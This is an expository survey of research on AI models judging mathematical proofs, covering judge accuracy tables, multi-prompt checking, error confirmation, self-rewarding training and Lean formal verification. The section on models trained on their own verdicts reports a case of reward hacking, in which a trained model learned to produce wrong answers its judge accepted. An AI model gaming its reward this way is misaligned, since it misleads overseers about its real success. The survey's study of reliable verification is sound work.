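Without special training, even the leading models of mid-2026 accepted many flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues had experts label 888 proofs that models had written for problems from university courses and doctoral exams. The selection favoured proofs on which a screening model kept changing its verdict, so these proofs are harder to judge than average.

| Judge | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
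|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% |

Better provers were generally better at rejecting flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models and 31 shared problems. That supports the capability rule, since false approvals are what damage a store. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which was the second-best prover in the table but accepted flawed proofs as often as gpt-oss-120b did. GPT-5.5, the strictest of the five, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'.

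A judge can still pass bad proofs when it has a correct one to compare against. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive models judged olympiad proofs using a reference proof and a marking scheme. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines judges' errors. Sometimes a judge repeats a proof's bad step and accepts it. Other times it identifies a missing argument, supplies one, and gives the proof credit for it. One of the paper's prompts uses this second tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

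No single prompt found enough of the errors. With the strictest one, gpt-oss-120b found the real error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs, while a set of 12 prompts together caught nearly all of them. Rejecting every proof that failed any check would discard too many valid ones, so Naik and colleagues ran 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one benchmark, this raised the balanced accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When no stronger judge is available, asking the same judge different questions probably helps more than repeating one question.

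Looking for an error and confirming one are also different tasks. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs, but 0.90 when it judged whether a specific reported error was real and serious. This helps explain why DeepSeek's second judge was useful. The paper's system searches the whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts of it for possible errors, and checks each one separately. On a set of Putnam problems, when allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, it rejected 70.4% of flawed proofs, compared with 38.4% for repeated votes on the whole proof. Training the model that confirms errors raised the share of flawed proofs rejected to 89.6%.

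Nie and colleagues also ran the system on 11 research papers released by OpenAI. In every paper, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. A mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's main result, but the strongest models clearly leave errors in their work that another judge can find.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

A model can also be trained with its own verdicts as the reward. This demands more of the judge than checking solutions before storing them, because training steers the generator towards whatever the judge approves, including incorrect solutions.

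In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a task in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the same model served as judge, and the results depended on which of four prompts it was given. Under three of them, the model being trained learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards diverged from its real success rate. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, as it did when a program checked the arithmetic instead.

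The researchers then had the model invent integration problems, solve them and judge its own solutions. It reached 43% on a qualifying exam for a university integration contest, which they describe as an 8% improvement. A further run was an exception to the capability rule, because the judge, GPT-4o, scored 42% on the exam and the model it judged scored 50%. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised that model's score to 67%. Integrals suit this arrangement because differentiating a proposed answer should give back the original expression, and differentiating is much easier than integrating.

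Training a model to judge answers may also make it better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared three models in 2026 and found that training a model only to judge its own answers raised its accuracy at solving problems about as much as training it to solve them.

### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof checker can check proofs from the most capable models without being able to find proofs itself. In Lean, the best-known checker, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a formally written proof against the definitions, axioms and earlier results. It rejects a proof with a missing step, however obvious the step may seem to a mathematician, and it applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a student or a model.

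The drawback of Lean is that proofs must be written in more detail. Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture, about three-dimensional spaces, filled fewer than 70 pages, and the book that later spelled it out ran to more than 500. A Lean version has to be more detailed than the book. According to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), mathematicians and AI agents wrote most of one within half a month.

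In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a related conjecture, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed a space for which this fails, and Lean accepted the proof, so confirming that the argument was valid didn't require a human or model better at topology than the one that wrote it.

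A Lean check covers only the theorem that was formalised. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the formal proof establishes one counterexample, whereas the six accompanying papers make further claims, including that there are infinitely many. The papers also reach the counterexample by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof, as Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*. The other route builds on Morrison's own earlier research, and Morrison jokes that "maybe it is nonsense!" before inviting readers to help formalise it. Storing all six papers for reuse because of the Lean proof would therefore mean accepting a good deal that Lean has not checked.

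### Confirming what the statement means

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind, and small choices can change its meaning. For example, if a statement declares its numbers to be natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right may mean something else. An extra assumption among the definitions can also make a hard theorem easy to prove.

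Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is therefore a separate job from running the proof checker. The first check listed in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) is whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. Whoever does this check has to understand the statement and the definitions behind it, but can leave the proof to the Lean kernel.

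Sometimes the original question is unclear. An AI system produced a Lean proof for problem 728 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's wording was vague at the time, and it was uncertain what Erdős had meant. Lean's kernel could confirm the answer to one precise version of the question, but people had to decide whether that version was the right one.

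Translation can also make a checker reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and reports on each step. Of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Rejecting a correct proof does less harm to a store than accepting a flawed one.

Using a language model to compare the statements brings back the problem of relying on a model judge. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested model judges on university-level proofs, including some where the statement to prove was false. The judges gave credit to invented proofs of false statements and took marks off solvers who had correctly pointed out the mistake. A false statement has no valid proof, so Lean would have rejected the invented proofs unless the translation had turned the statement into a true one.
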